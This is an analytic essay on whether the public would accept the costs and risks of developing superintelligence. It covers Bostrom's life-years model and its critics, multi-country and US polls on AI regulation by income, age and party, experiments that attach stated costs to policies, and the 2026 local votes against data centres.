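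Yudkowsky and Soares go further and claim that the sick and dying have better odds of survival if humanity backs off from building superintelligence. That follows if building it soon would almost certainly kill everyone, but not if the risk is 10%, and an 80-year-old could then reasonably disagree with them.

### Children, descendants and consent

An 80-year-old may also have grandchildren. In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objects that counting life-years leaves out much of what ordinary people want, such as happy lives for their children or a world that does not end. Suppose the badly off person has a child with 60 good years left, values the child's years as much as their own, and expects the child to receive the same share of AI's gains. Under the formula, the parent's limit on acceptable risk drops from 80% to 62% if each receives a full share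 of the gains, and from 29% to 14% if each receives a tenth of a full share.

Bostrom replies that people love their parents as well as their children. Young people who could wait may want AI sooner for their parents' sake, so the effects on the best date for everyone may roughly cancel out. That seems plausible for the population as a whole, but it also brings the dates that old and young people prefer closer together, which weakens the prediction that the old will want AI sooner than the young.

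The cancelling also doesn't work for people not yet born, who have no say and no living parents to worry about. One reader of Bostrom's paper reran his basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the launch moved from eight months away to 11 years away. By Bostrom's formula, the longer wait cuts the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%.

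It is unclear how many people would make that sacrifice. Another participant in the discussion cites falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. Birth rates are a poor measure, since a couple may have only one child because rent is high and still care whether humanity survives.

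Barnett gives little weight to the distant future for a different reason. If AI destroyed humanity, he argues, the AI systems might build a civilisation of their own, so the main loss would be the deaths of the eight billion people alive today. Toby Tremlett replies that people could use AI to make biological weapons that wiped out humanity before AI could run its own power plants, leaving no civilisation at all. David Denkenberger replies that futures run by humans and by AI are very unlikely to be equally valuable, so it matters enormously which one comes about. Barnett answers that stopping an AI takeover today may only postpone the loss of human control. Denkenberger also thinks that loss is probable, but says that even a small chance of keeping control for good would leave the stakes enormous.

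In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that ordinary people share the preferences in Bostrom's models, and he objects to deciding on their behalf how much AI risk to accept. He thinks that most people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He rejects as paternalistic the idea of telling them they are confused about what they want and pressing ahead. His claim about ordinary people is a guess, and their reaction to a strange question about living to 1,000 may reveal little about what a dying patient would risk for a cure. But his guess is at least as plausible as the assumption that people want to maximise their expected years of life.

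An earlier paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025), discusses the "Faust parameter", computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term for the highest risk of extinction a person would accept for continued AI development. Aaronson puts his own at 2%, far below the limits that the share formula produces. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because the risks add up. If every release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

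In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He does not want to give every individual a veto, which would block almost any large project. Replying to a related criticism from Kulveit, Bostrom says that a patient can use an analysis of the risks and still make the final decision. But in surgery, the patient who consents is the one who may die. A dying person who chose an early launch would be choosing for everyone else too, and Yudkowsky and Soares write that, to their knowledge, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they would want to.

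## Which groups want AI slowed or regulated?

Pollsters have often asked the general public, though not dying people specifically, whether AI is moving too fast and whether governments should regulate it, and most people say yes to both. The differences between groups matter more here, because the gains-go-elsewhere hypothesis predicts that the people who expect to gain least from AI will be the most eager to restrict it.

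### An experiment in seven countries

The most detailed evidence comes from two political scientists at Swedish universities. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between policies whose features vary at random. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals could differ in three ways:

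- Aim: to strengthen people's safety against AI harms, or to strengthen technological innovation in AI.
- Author: government authorities or technology firms.
- Reach: national or international.

Features were combined at random, so the effect of each can be measured separately. The aim of a proposal mattered most, with people choosing safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals (roughly 56% of the time against 44%). They also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but by only about three points each. The preference for safety was similar in all three fields.

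The 12 points understate the preference for safety when people had to choose between the two aims. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. In the other 57%, judging from these figures, people picked safety about 60% of the time. Neither proposal described what people would have to give up.

The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. In China it was small, and statistically significant only before the researchers weighted the sample to match the population. Yet Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI needs regulation, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale, while Indians agreed least, averaging 4.8. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in both countries care more about growth driven by technology. National income cannot fully explain the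 differences, since China is in the same World Bank income category as Brazil and South Africa, where people preferred safety more clearly.

### Richer people want rules, but less often for safety

Two of the results on social position seem to conflict. In the first, respondents rated how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, on a seven-point scale, before the experiment began. People with high incomes scored 0.62 points above people with low incomes, and the most educated scored 0.66 points above the least educated. These differences remain after adjusting for country, age, occupation, views about AI and other factors. They are also fairly large, since people who saw AI mainly as a risk scored only 0.63 points above those who saw it mainly as an opportunity.

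The second result comes from the experiment. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had a high income, a high level of education and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 people who had none of the three. They left out everyone in between. Elites' preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 percentage points weaker than non-elites'. If the preference among non-elites was close to the overall 12 points, the preference among elites was only three or four.

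The two results are compatible because the first question is about whether AI needs rules and the experiment is about what the rules should be for. A manager may want regulation that settles who is liable for an AI system's mistakes, so the firm can use it with confidence. A cashier may have no strong opinion about regulation in general but still clearly prefer one of the two aims. Elites were also 8.6 points more inclined than non-elites to want governments to write the rules. They apparently want government involved but are less insistent than non-elites that it put safety first.

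Some of the elite gap may reflect differences between countries. India and China had the largest shares of highly educated respondents (58% and 46%) and high-income respondents (48% and 35%), so they probably supplied many of the elites. They also had the weakest preference for safety. The researchers adjusted for country when they analysed agreement with regulation, but they describe no such adjustment for the elite comparison.

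Evidence from within one country suggests that the gap is not just a result of who was sampled. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) report an October 2025 survey that asked 2,519 Americans whether they supported industry funding for AI research. Support was 46% among people with incomes below $35,000 and 68% among those with $200,000 or more. It was 39% among people with no more than a high-school education and 61% among college graduates. These results suggest that richer and more educated Americans are more eager for AI to advance, although people who support research may also support safety rules.

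The education result is less reliable than the income result. Only about 1,100 of the 14,239 respondents in the seven countries belonged to the lowest education group. In the UK there were about 60, and the weighting counted some British respondents more than 16 times to compensate. People with little education who join an online survey panel may also be unusual in other ways. The analysis of agreement and the elite comparison were exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not committed to them in advance as they had to the main tests.

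Sex, occupation, left-right ideology and trust in government made no detectable difference to whether people thought AI needed regulation. The result for trust fits poorly with the nothing-to-protect hypothesis, which predicts that distrustful people will be less supportive. But respondents gave up nothing by agreeing that AI "requires regulation", and the hypothesis allows for people to approve of regulation until they have to pay for it. Trust did affect who people wanted to write the rules, with those who trusted government favouring governments more strongly.

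Lundgren and Tallberg infer from the result on occupation that worry about losing jobs to AI is widespread, not confined to certain workers. That may be right, but their categories are so broad that they could hide differences between threatened and safe jobs. For example, a translator whose work AI can already do and a surgeon whose work it can't would both count as professionals.

The most direct evidence on the gains-go-elsewhere hypothesis comes from another part of the survey, which asked respondents whether they expected AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare to affect them personally for better or for worse. In all three fields, those who expected to be worse off had a stronger preference for safety. Unlike a comparison of rich and poor, this links each person's expectations to their own choices. However, a general dislike of AI could explain both. The hypothesis also requires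 only that people expect no gain, and expecting harm is a stronger reason to restrict AI.

### Income and education in American polls

In American polls, people's expectations of AI vary widely with income, but their support for regulating it hardly varies. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults by telephone in March 2026. In households with incomes below $50,000, 60% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 41% in households above $200,000. The share who said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI was 74% in the poorest group, 75% in the richest, and 74% and 77% in the two groups between them.

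Poorer people were more likely to give no answer about regulation (14% against 8%). Among those who did answer, 87% of the poorest group and 82% of the richest wanted the government to do more, a difference too small to rely on. The gap in non-answers suggests one reason why Lundgren and Tallberg found more agreement among the rich. People without an opinion may choose the middle of a seven-point scale, which lowers their group's average even if few people in the group oppose regulation.

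Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,562 adults the same questions a year earlier. Then, 59% of the poorest group and 30% of the richest expected more harm than good. The gap shrank from 29 points to 19 because better-off people became more pessimistic, while the poorest group's views hardly changed. Among households with incomes between $100,000 and $200,000, the share expecting more harm rose from 37% to 55%.

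Demand for regulation did not follow these expectations closely. It rose from 65% to 75% in the richest group, which also grew more pessimistic. But it also rose by five points in the poorest group, whose expectations had barely changed. Among households earning between $50,000 and $100,000, it did not rise at all, although the share expecting harm went up by nine points.

Perhaps people judge regulation by what they expect AI to do to the country rather than to themselves. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 49% thought AI was very or extremely risky for society, but only 24% thought it was that risky for themselves. Perceived risk to society was also almost identical across education levels. Someone earning $250,000 who feels personally safe can still worry about fraud, elections or their children's careers.

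Lower-income Americans are more worried about AI taking their families' jobs. YouGov (2026) reports that 56% of Americans with family incomes under $50,000 are somewhat or very worried that AI will replace jobs they or their families rely on, compared with 47% of those with higher incomes. The nine-point gap is real but modest, considering how much less a richer family would usually suffer from a few months without work.

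Demand for regulation differs more by education, with more educated people wanting more of it, as in the seven-country study. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 80% of college graduates said the government was not doing enough, compared with 71% of people without a degree. In 2025 the figures were 71% and 68%. American graduates lean towards the Democrats, who are much more critical of the government on this subject, so party may explain part of the gap.

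How much people use AI shows more directly than their income whether they gain from it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) groups Americans by how often they had used AI in the past month. In June and July 2026, 71% of non-users said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 63% of heavy users. The gap was about the same in February and March, at 67% and 60%. This fits the hypothesis that people are more likely to want AI regulated when its gains go to others. However, the summer survey included only 253 non-users and 483 heavy users, so chance alone could produce a gap of up to about nine points. The spring survey adds little evidence because most of the respondents were the same people.

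The 63% is probably the more surprising figure, because people who use AI many times a month presumably benefit from it, yet they still want more regulation by a wide margin. Non-users were also twice as likely as heavy users to say the government had done too much (13% against 6%), so some people who get nothing from AI don't want it restricted.

### Sex and race

Women are more pessimistic than men about AI. In Quinnipiac University's 2026 poll, 61% of women and 49% of men expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life. Similar shares, 75% of women and 72% of men, said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. That gap had been ten points a year earlier, and it narrowed as more men came to hold this view. The seven-country study, which had a much larger sample, found no difference between the sexes on whether AI needs regulation.

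In the Groundwork survey, Black workers were three times as likely as white workers to expect AI to replace their job. If expected losses increase support for restrictions, Black Americans should be more supportive than white Americans. But neither Quinnipiac nor Annenberg gives results by race, so their polls can't test this. Even if they did, a national poll of 1,400 adults would include only about 170 Black respondents. With Quinnipiac's weighting, the margin of error for a group that size would be nearly ten points either way, enough to hide most of the differences discussed so far.

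### Older people do not want more speed

In YouGov's poll of May 2026, 79% of Americans aged 65 and over said AI was moving too fast, the highest share of any age group, compared with 64% of adults under 30. Yet a purely self-interested calculation like Bostrom's implies that older people should be the most impatient for AI.

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 73% of people aged 65 and over said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Doubt about AI's medical value does not explain this, since 63% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, compared with 43% of people under 30. Fear for their own jobs does not explain it either, since 73% of the older group were not working.

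Older people may expect the cures to arrive too late for them, or be thinking of their grandchildren. They may also say "too fast" because they find AI bewildering, without wanting the government to delay it. About a third of them had not used AI in the month before Annenberg's summer survey, compared with 15% of those under 30. These answers don't refute Bostrom's argument about people's interests, but a politician who sped up AI for older people's benefit could not claim that they had asked for it.

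In the YouGov poll, younger adults were the most worried about jobs, with 60% of under-30s somewhat or very worried, but also the most hopeful that everyone would share in AI's economic gains. About 45% thought this at least somewhat likely, compared with less than a third of people aged 45 and over. This hope may be one reason why fewer younger adults thought AI was moving too fast, though young and old differ in too many other ways to be sure.

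Another pollster found the opposite age pattern a few months later. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults in late September 2026. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), people under 30 were more concerned than people aged 60 or older.

Young people's views may really have changed. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 47% of adults aged 18 to 29 think AI does more harm than good, up from 36% in 2025 and 27% in 2024. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Generation Z (born in 1997 or later) who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 42% to 55% in a year. But each of those surveys came before the YouGov poll or may overlap with it, so they can't show what happened between May and September. The two pollsters also use different panels.

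On regulation, as opposed to pace, age makes little difference in the US. In Annenberg's summer survey, 74% of the youngest group and 70% of the oldest said the government had done too little, and people in between were slightly less likely to say so. Across the seven countries in Lundgren and Tallberg's study, however, agreement that AI requires regulation rose steadily with age. People aged 65 and over scored 0.6 points above those under 35.

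### Party divides Americans more than income does

The clearest divisions in the American polls are between the parties. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, a gap of 29 points. The gap between the richest and poorest households was one point. In Annenberg's summer survey, the gap between the parties was 22 points.

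Both questions are partly about a Republican administration, so loyal Republicans have a reason to defend its record. Questions about the pace of AI avoid that problem, in principle. In YouGov's May poll, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said AI was moving too fast. Three weeks later, in YouGov's next poll on the subject, the figures were 71% and 66% (YouGov, 2026).

By late September the parties were further apart. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held that view in an AP-NORC poll. The Democratic figure is almost the same as YouGov's in May, while the Republican one is 14 points lower. President Trump had meanwhile argued against slowing AI development for fear of losing ground to China, and some Republicans may have followed his lead. This is only a guess, because the two polls came from different pollsters,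 but if it is right, Republican support for slowing AI depends partly on what Republican leaders say.

The parties still agree on a lot. About eight in ten adults, with similar shares of Democrats and Republicans, told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The parties also agreed about protecting workers. About half of adults gave promoting innovation the same importance. This order is similar to the one in the seven-country experiment, although AP-NORC's respondents did not have to choose between priorities.

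Party loyalty also makes comparisons between social groups harder to interpret. If a group leans Democratic, its members will tend to favour AI regulation for reasons that have little to do with their own stake in AI. Quinnipiac gives results by party and by income, but not by income within each party. The partisan divide may be limited to the United States, since Lundgren and Tallberg found that views on inequality, public ownership and the role of government did not predict support for AI regulation across their seven countries.

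### The polls side by side

The table gives the main American results. All the questions are paraphrased except for the pollsters' key terms.

| Poll | Question | Date | Sample | Result and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | Is the government doing enough to regulate AI? | 3–7 April 2025 | 1,562 adults, random telephone | 69% no. Under $50,000: 69%; over $200,000: 65%. Women 74%, men 64% |
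| Quinnipiac University | Same | 19–23 March 2026 | 1,397 adults, random telephone | 74% no. Under $50,000: 74%; over $200,000: 75%. Degree 80%, no degree 71%. Democrats 88%, Republicans 59% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 17 February–20 March 2026 | 1,330 adults, randomly recruited online panel | 65% too little. Non-users 67%, heavy users 60%. Democrats 77%, Republicans 53% |
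| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Same | 16 June–19 July 2026 | 1,320 adults, mostly the same people | 68% too little. Non-users 71%, heavy users 63%. Democrats 80%, Republicans 58% |
| YouGov | Is AI moving too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 9–11 May 2026 | 1,549 adult citizens, online panel | 71% too fast. Aged 65 and over 79%, under 30 64%. Democrats 77%, Republicans 68% |
| Labow (AP-NORC) | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults, randomly recruited panel | 64% too fast. Democrats 76%, Republicans 54% |
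| Gallup | Does AI do more harm than good? | 2026 | US adults, Gallup's panel | 39% more harm. Aged 18 to 29: 47% |

Small differences between the overall figures mean little, because the answer options affect them. In YouGov's polls, the share saying "too fast" fell from 71% to 65% in three weeks. But the three answers add up to 100% in the first poll and only 88% in the second, which leaves about 12% who were unsure or did not answer. Excluding them raises the second figure to 74%. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which 63% said "too quickly" and 16% were unsure. Excluding the unsure raises that figure to 75%.

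### Who is missing from the data

Larger samples would solve the problem of small subgroups, but people missing from the surveys are harder to deal with. The company that ran the seven-country survey recruits its panels online, so people who are rarely online are unlikely to join. AP-NORC and Annenberg recruit at random, and Quinnipiac dials random telephone numbers, but anyone can still refuse to take part. People who expect little from institutions may well be more likely to refuse. Pollsters can give extra weight to the poor people who do answer, but that won't help if their views differ from those of the poor people who refuse.

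Comparing groups can also hide what individuals think. Suppose that within every income group, the people who expect harm from AI are the ones who want it regulated. Poorer people expect more harm, so they should want more regulation on average, unless richer people have other reasons to want it. Richer people might, for example, know more about AI, which Lundgren and Tallberg found is associated with more support for regulation. Average support could then be the same across income groups even though personal expectations strongly affected individuals' views.

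Finding out would require comparing each person's expected benefit from AI with their support for restrictions, which few studies have done. The seven-country study comes closest because it asked about personal effects. Eom and colleagues asked Americans how much AI would benefit them personally, but not whether they wanted to restrict it. Quinnipiac asked about regulation, harm and whether the people leading AI development represent the respondent's interests, but its tables don't compare views on regulation with the other two answers. In 2026, only 5% of Americans said those people represent their interests and 47% said they don't, with little difference between rich and poor.

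Comparisons by satisfaction with the political system are rarer still. Lundgren and Tallberg's result on trust in government comes closest. Their questionnaire also covered economic satisfaction, but they don't compare people's choices by it. American pollsters already have some of the data for such a comparison. In the May poll by The Economist/YouGov (2026), 62% of respondents said the country was on the wrong track. An analyst could compare their views on the pace of AI with everyone else's in an afternoon. The test would be rough because many people who say "wrong track" simply dislike the party in power, so the analyst would have to make the comparison separately for Democrats and Republicans.

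## Does support hold when the costs are stated?

The polls in which most Americans want AI slowed or regulated do not mention any costs, so respondents count as supporters whether or not they would still want stricter rules if they had to pay for them.

Many respondents probably have little idea what a safety measure would cost. Even AI's most visible costs are unfamiliar to many people. Plautz and Marshall (2026), in *What do people know about data centers?*, report a January 2026 Politico poll in which roughly a quarter of adults did not know what a data centre was or got its main function wrong. Some thought it was a factory that makes phones and computers.

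Voters also weigh AI against other concerns. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* describes a survey in which AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues, although it had risen more than any other issue in a year. A voter who ranks AI that low can sincerely favour a pause and still refuse to pay $10 a month for one.

### How to put a price on an answer

A stated-cost question names what the respondent or the country would give up for a policy. The most informative kind randomly assigns different costs to different people. Suppose a pollster wants to know how many people would accept the 90-day wait between models that Amodei proposes. The pollster recruits 4,000 adults and splits them at random into four equal groups. All four read the same description of the wait, but the first group reads nothing about cost. The second reads that the wait would add $5 a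 month to their household's bills, and the third that it would add $20. The fourth reads that the wait would delay some new medical treatments by three months.

Because people are assigned to the groups at random, the groups should be alike in other ways, and the pollster can attribute a large gap in support to the cost. If 70% of the first group and 50% of the third support the wait, the $20 charge has reduced support by 20 points. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points.

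The same experiment could test the nothing-to-protect hypothesis by comparing how far support drops among people who expect little from institutions and among everyone else. But comparing two drops takes far more respondents than measuring one. If half the sample expected little from institutions, chance could make the two drops differ by nearly nine points. Halving that error would take 16,000 people. Lundgren and Tallberg had almost that many in their seven-country experiment, and adding a monthly cost as a fourth feature of each proposal would have provided much of the evidence needed.

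### Fathom's survey

Fathom, an American AI governance nonprofit, made the most direct attempt to find out what people would trade for AI rules. It published the results in *AI Governance* in spring 2026. Forbes Tate Partners surveyed 2,036 people online between 29 January and 4 February, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). Respondents first rated the importance of 20 principles for a good future with AI, then considered the principles with costs attached, and finally chose between principles that might conflict.

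Fathom reported that support "barely moved" when costs to companies and to innovation were stated. Verification of AI products was still important to 86% of respondents "even if it slows innovation", and accountability for harm was still important to 87% even if it exposed companies to liability.

That stability is weaker evidence than it looks. The same people answered both versions in one sitting, and someone who has just called verification important may not want to contradict themselves. Calling a principle important is also easier than backing a particular law. Liability for AI companies costs most respondents nothing, and people who want companies to pay for the harm they cause would see the cost to companies as the point of the policy.

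Support held up less well when the cost was American control. Axios reports that 47% of respondents supported international cooperation, and that naming a cost, that the United States would have to cede control, reduced this by 13 points to 34%. With no cost named, 83% supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things a person can, until its risks are better understood. Slowing AGI is a different policy from cooperating with other countries, so the gap between 83% and 47% is not the effect of a cost.

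In a direct choice, 49% preferred international coordination on AGI and 41% preferred that the US keep full control of its own course. Support for coordination is higher here than the 34% would suggest, perhaps because respondents had to compare it with the US acting alone. But if the US slowed down by itself, foreign developers could catch up, so many of the 83% who want AGI slowed may reject the arrangement that would make a slowdown last.

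Child safety ranked highest among Fathom's 20 principles, with 90% calling it "very important". But Fathom reports that the public was split over whether companies should have to verify a product's safety for children before launch or could release it sooner and monitor it afterwards. This survey item comes closest to a real safety measure, because respondents had to say whether they would wait for a product.

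Fathom found strong support for trust and accountability in every demographic group. On coordination, Republicans were the only group to prefer national control. The heaviest users of AI, who are somewhat younger, more male and more Republican, were the most willing to give up governance for speed. This fits the gains-go-elsewhere hypothesis, since heavy users presumably have more to lose from a slowdown, but their age and party could also explain it. The published summary does not break the answers down by income or trust in government, which would be more useful here.

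Philanthropists fund Fathom, which takes no money from corporations, including AI laboratories, but it has a policy interest in the results. In its press release *New Poll*, Fathom links the results to state bills that would create a system of independent verification for AI products, and verification is one of the things respondents rated highly.

### Falling behind China, waiting for breakthroughs

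Other pollsters have asked about the cost that opponents of regulation mention most often, which is losing the lead in AI to China. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes a survey of 2,702 registered voters that the polling company Change Research conducted in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if the United States might lose its lead. More Republicans favoured regulation on those terms than opposed it. Swartz works for Change Research and names no outside sponsor. He gives no percentages for this question, so the majority could be slim. The question also presented the loss only as a possibility, so respondents could choose stricter rules while assuming that the United States would stay ahead.

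Voters in two Fox News polls seemed more willing to risk the US lead in AI than to coordinate with other countries. In the first poll, eight in ten favoured a careful approach to managing AI's risks, while two in ten favoured moving rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. In the second, in May 2026, voters split 51% to 49% on whether the US should coordinate with other countries or act independently. About six in ten Democrats chose coordination, and about six in ten Republicans chose independence.

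The 2025 Axios Harris poll asked about a different drawback, delayed breakthroughs. Axios' *Americans to business* reports that 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% wanted them to move quickly, even if that meant mistakes. The wording favours the slow option by pairing it with success and the fast one with mistakes. The question also did not offer a moderate pace. Axios, a news outlet, ran the poll with the Harris polling company, and neither has an obvious stake in slower AI, so the tilt looks like careless wording.

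Support for slow development in that poll was highest among older people, at 91% of baby boomers compared with 63% of millennials. But in the Fox News question about China, voters aged 65 and over were among those more inclined to push ahead, while voters under 30 were more inclined to go slowly. The polls differ in other ways too, but older Americans plausibly mind losing to China more than they mind waiting for inventions. If so, the drawback a pollster names affects which groups appear to support going slowly.

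### When the alternative changes

The AI Policy Institute, an American research group that polls on AI policy, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It asked them to choose between policies in pairs. The three main options were no regulation, mandatory safety measures for the most advanced models ("guardrails") and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's.

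- Guardrails beat no regulation by 78% to 8%.
- Guardrails beat the ban by 66% to 21%.
- The ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%.

The ban is in effect a pause, and support for it was 63% or 21%, depending on which other options were offered. The progress lost would be the same in both cases, and neither question mentioned it. Many people evidently regard a pause as better than nothing but worse than ordinary regulation. Legislatures can almost always choose ordinary regulation, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how much support a pause would have in an actual debate.

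The institute writes that it paired most options with their strongest objection. The question behind the 78%, whose full wording appears in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), seems inconsistent with that claim. The guardrails option mentions bioweapons and AI that evades human control. The no-regulation option says that users would bear responsibility for illegal activity, but it mentions no benefit, such as earlier cures or cheaper services, for respondents to weigh against protection from a disaster.

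Elsewhere in the poll, the institute did include objections, and support was lower but still a majority in each case. Respondents backed mandatory safety tests by 71% to 13% after reading that the tests might slow innovation and give the government too much control. They backed having government experts test models for national security risks by 59% to 23% after a similar warning. Shared international safety standards had support of 55% to 26% after a warning that foreign governments might gain influence and China might pull ahead. That result is more favorable to cooperation than those from Fathom and Fox News, perhaps because the question compared the standards to aviation rules and did not say that America would give up control. The institute designed and ran the poll itself, and its report names no outside funder.

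### A cost to the respondent

In almost all of these questions, the stated cost falls on AI companies or the country, so the answers do not show what costs people would accept for themselves.

Fathom came closest to stating the costs, because some of its trade-offs, as Axios describes them, involved higher costs for taxpayers. But without an amount, one respondent may imagine a dollar a year and another a thousand.

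The Axios Harris question comes closest to asking about a delayed treatment, but a "breakthrough" could as easily be a better chatbot as a cancer drug. People do value medical breakthroughs. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports that 57% of Americans in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring 2026 survey expected AI to benefit medical research, a far larger share than for any other field. Support for going slowly would probably fall if the question named a later treatment for the respondent's own illness. It is unclear by how much, because experiments that weigh an AI safety measure against a tax, a higher price or a later treatment for the respondent are hard to find and may not exist.

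The best evidence on personal costs comes from data centres, although there people would pay to let AI expand rather than for safety measures. In Public First's online poll of 2,093 adults for Politico, 37% supported a new data centre near their home and 28% opposed it. The pollsters then asked supporters whether they would still want it if it raised household bills. The table combines results from Plautz and Marshall with those in FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home*, and converts them into shares of all adults.

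| Extra cost per month | Original supporters still in favour | Share of all adults (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 37% |
| $5 | Just over two thirds | About 25% |
| $10 | About half | About 19% |
| $25 | 39% | About 14% |
| $50 | About a third | About 12% |

Support fell almost as much when the cost rose from nothing to $5 as when it rose from $5 to $50. Many people seem to care more about whether they pay at all than about how much they pay. Plautz and Marshall point to a similar pattern in a 2023 University of Chicago poll on climate change, in which most people would pay $1 a month, 43% would pay $10 and 36% would pay $40.

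If supporters of mandatory safety tests reacted the same way, the AI Policy Institute's 71% would fall to just under half at $5 a month and to about a quarter at $50. The drop could be smaller. Christopher Borick, a political scientist at Muhlenberg College, takes the rapid fall in support for data centres as a sign that this support is not very intense, and people may feel more strongly about keeping AI under control. Testing should also be cheap. A charge of $5 a month on every American household would raise about $8 billion a year, surely more than the cost of examining a handful of companies' models. A long pause could cost households much more, and its cost would be harder to predict.

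Factors other than price also affected support in the Politico poll. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 49% backed a plan to build more data centres across the country, but only 28% did when the question described it as President Trump's push to develop AI. Some may have been reacting to the mention of AI, which the first version left out.

### What voters did in November 2026

When surveys ask about hypothetical prices, people tend to say they would pay more than they actually do. Votes are better evidence of what people will act on. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes a CNBC count of 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states on 3 November 2026, and the industry lost all but one of them.

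The measures varied a good deal. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that 21 of the measures were in Ohio. Four Ohio communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned all data centres. One Wisconsin community will now require a public vote on any development costing more than $450 million. Some of the votes in Illinois and New Jersey were advisory. The industry's one success was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

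These results show more commitment than a poll does. Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that 77% of voters sided against data centres, and that citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures. Residents had to organise to get those measures onto the ballot, so the 41 places are not typical. A measure is most likely to appear where opposition is already strong.

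Voters' reasons for opposing data centres had little to do with catastrophic risk. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, names electricity costs, local control and land use. Trapnell adds water and noise, and Mahoney adds air pollution. Jamil Davis, who canvassed in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time. Residents who expect a data centre to raise their electricity bills can vote against it to save money, whereas a safety measure could cost them money.

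Voters did give something up, since data centres bring tax revenue, investment and some jobs. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes a November 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans, in which nearly two thirds expected a large centre in their area to create long-term jobs. But whether people thought the centre would improve life in their community predicted support nearly three times as strongly as any other factor, including electricity prices. The votes therefore suggest that people will forgo economic gains to protect their surroundings, but that benefit is more immediate than a lower risk of disaster.

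Researchers disagree about whether opponents of data centres are also objecting to AI. Stephen Ansolabehere, the Harvard political scientist who designed that survey, concluded that Americans judge data centres much as they judge other big industrial projects. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia, reached the opposite conclusion from a randomised experiment, in which people judged data centres by their opinion of the AI industry but judged landfills, warehouses and nuclear plants on their own merits.

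The Virginia experiment is probably the better guide to the November votes, because it compared facilities directly and took place in the second half of 2026 or shortly before. Opinion had changed fast by then. Politico's *Poll* (2026) found that the share of Americans who opposed a data centre within three miles of their home rose from 28% in January to 50% in October. A survey by the consulting firm Milltown Partners, reported in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), found that only a small fraction of opponents live near a data centre. Milltown advises leading AI companies, and this finding suits their interests.

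Mahoney places the votes in a longer struggle over polluting industry in Black neighbourhoods, where residents live with the harm while others get the benefits. This is close to the gains-go-elsewhere hypothesis, and the votes are the best behavioural evidence for it so far. They show that people will restrict AI when they expect it to harm them and profit someone else, but not that the same people would pay to reduce a danger everyone shares.

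Most opponents of local data centres may not want less AI. In a May 2026 Rainey Center poll, 48% of voters said they would put local concerns about electricity and water first even if more data centres were built overseas, while 28% would make it easier to build at home. A data centre built abroad can train the same models, perhaps under weaker rules.

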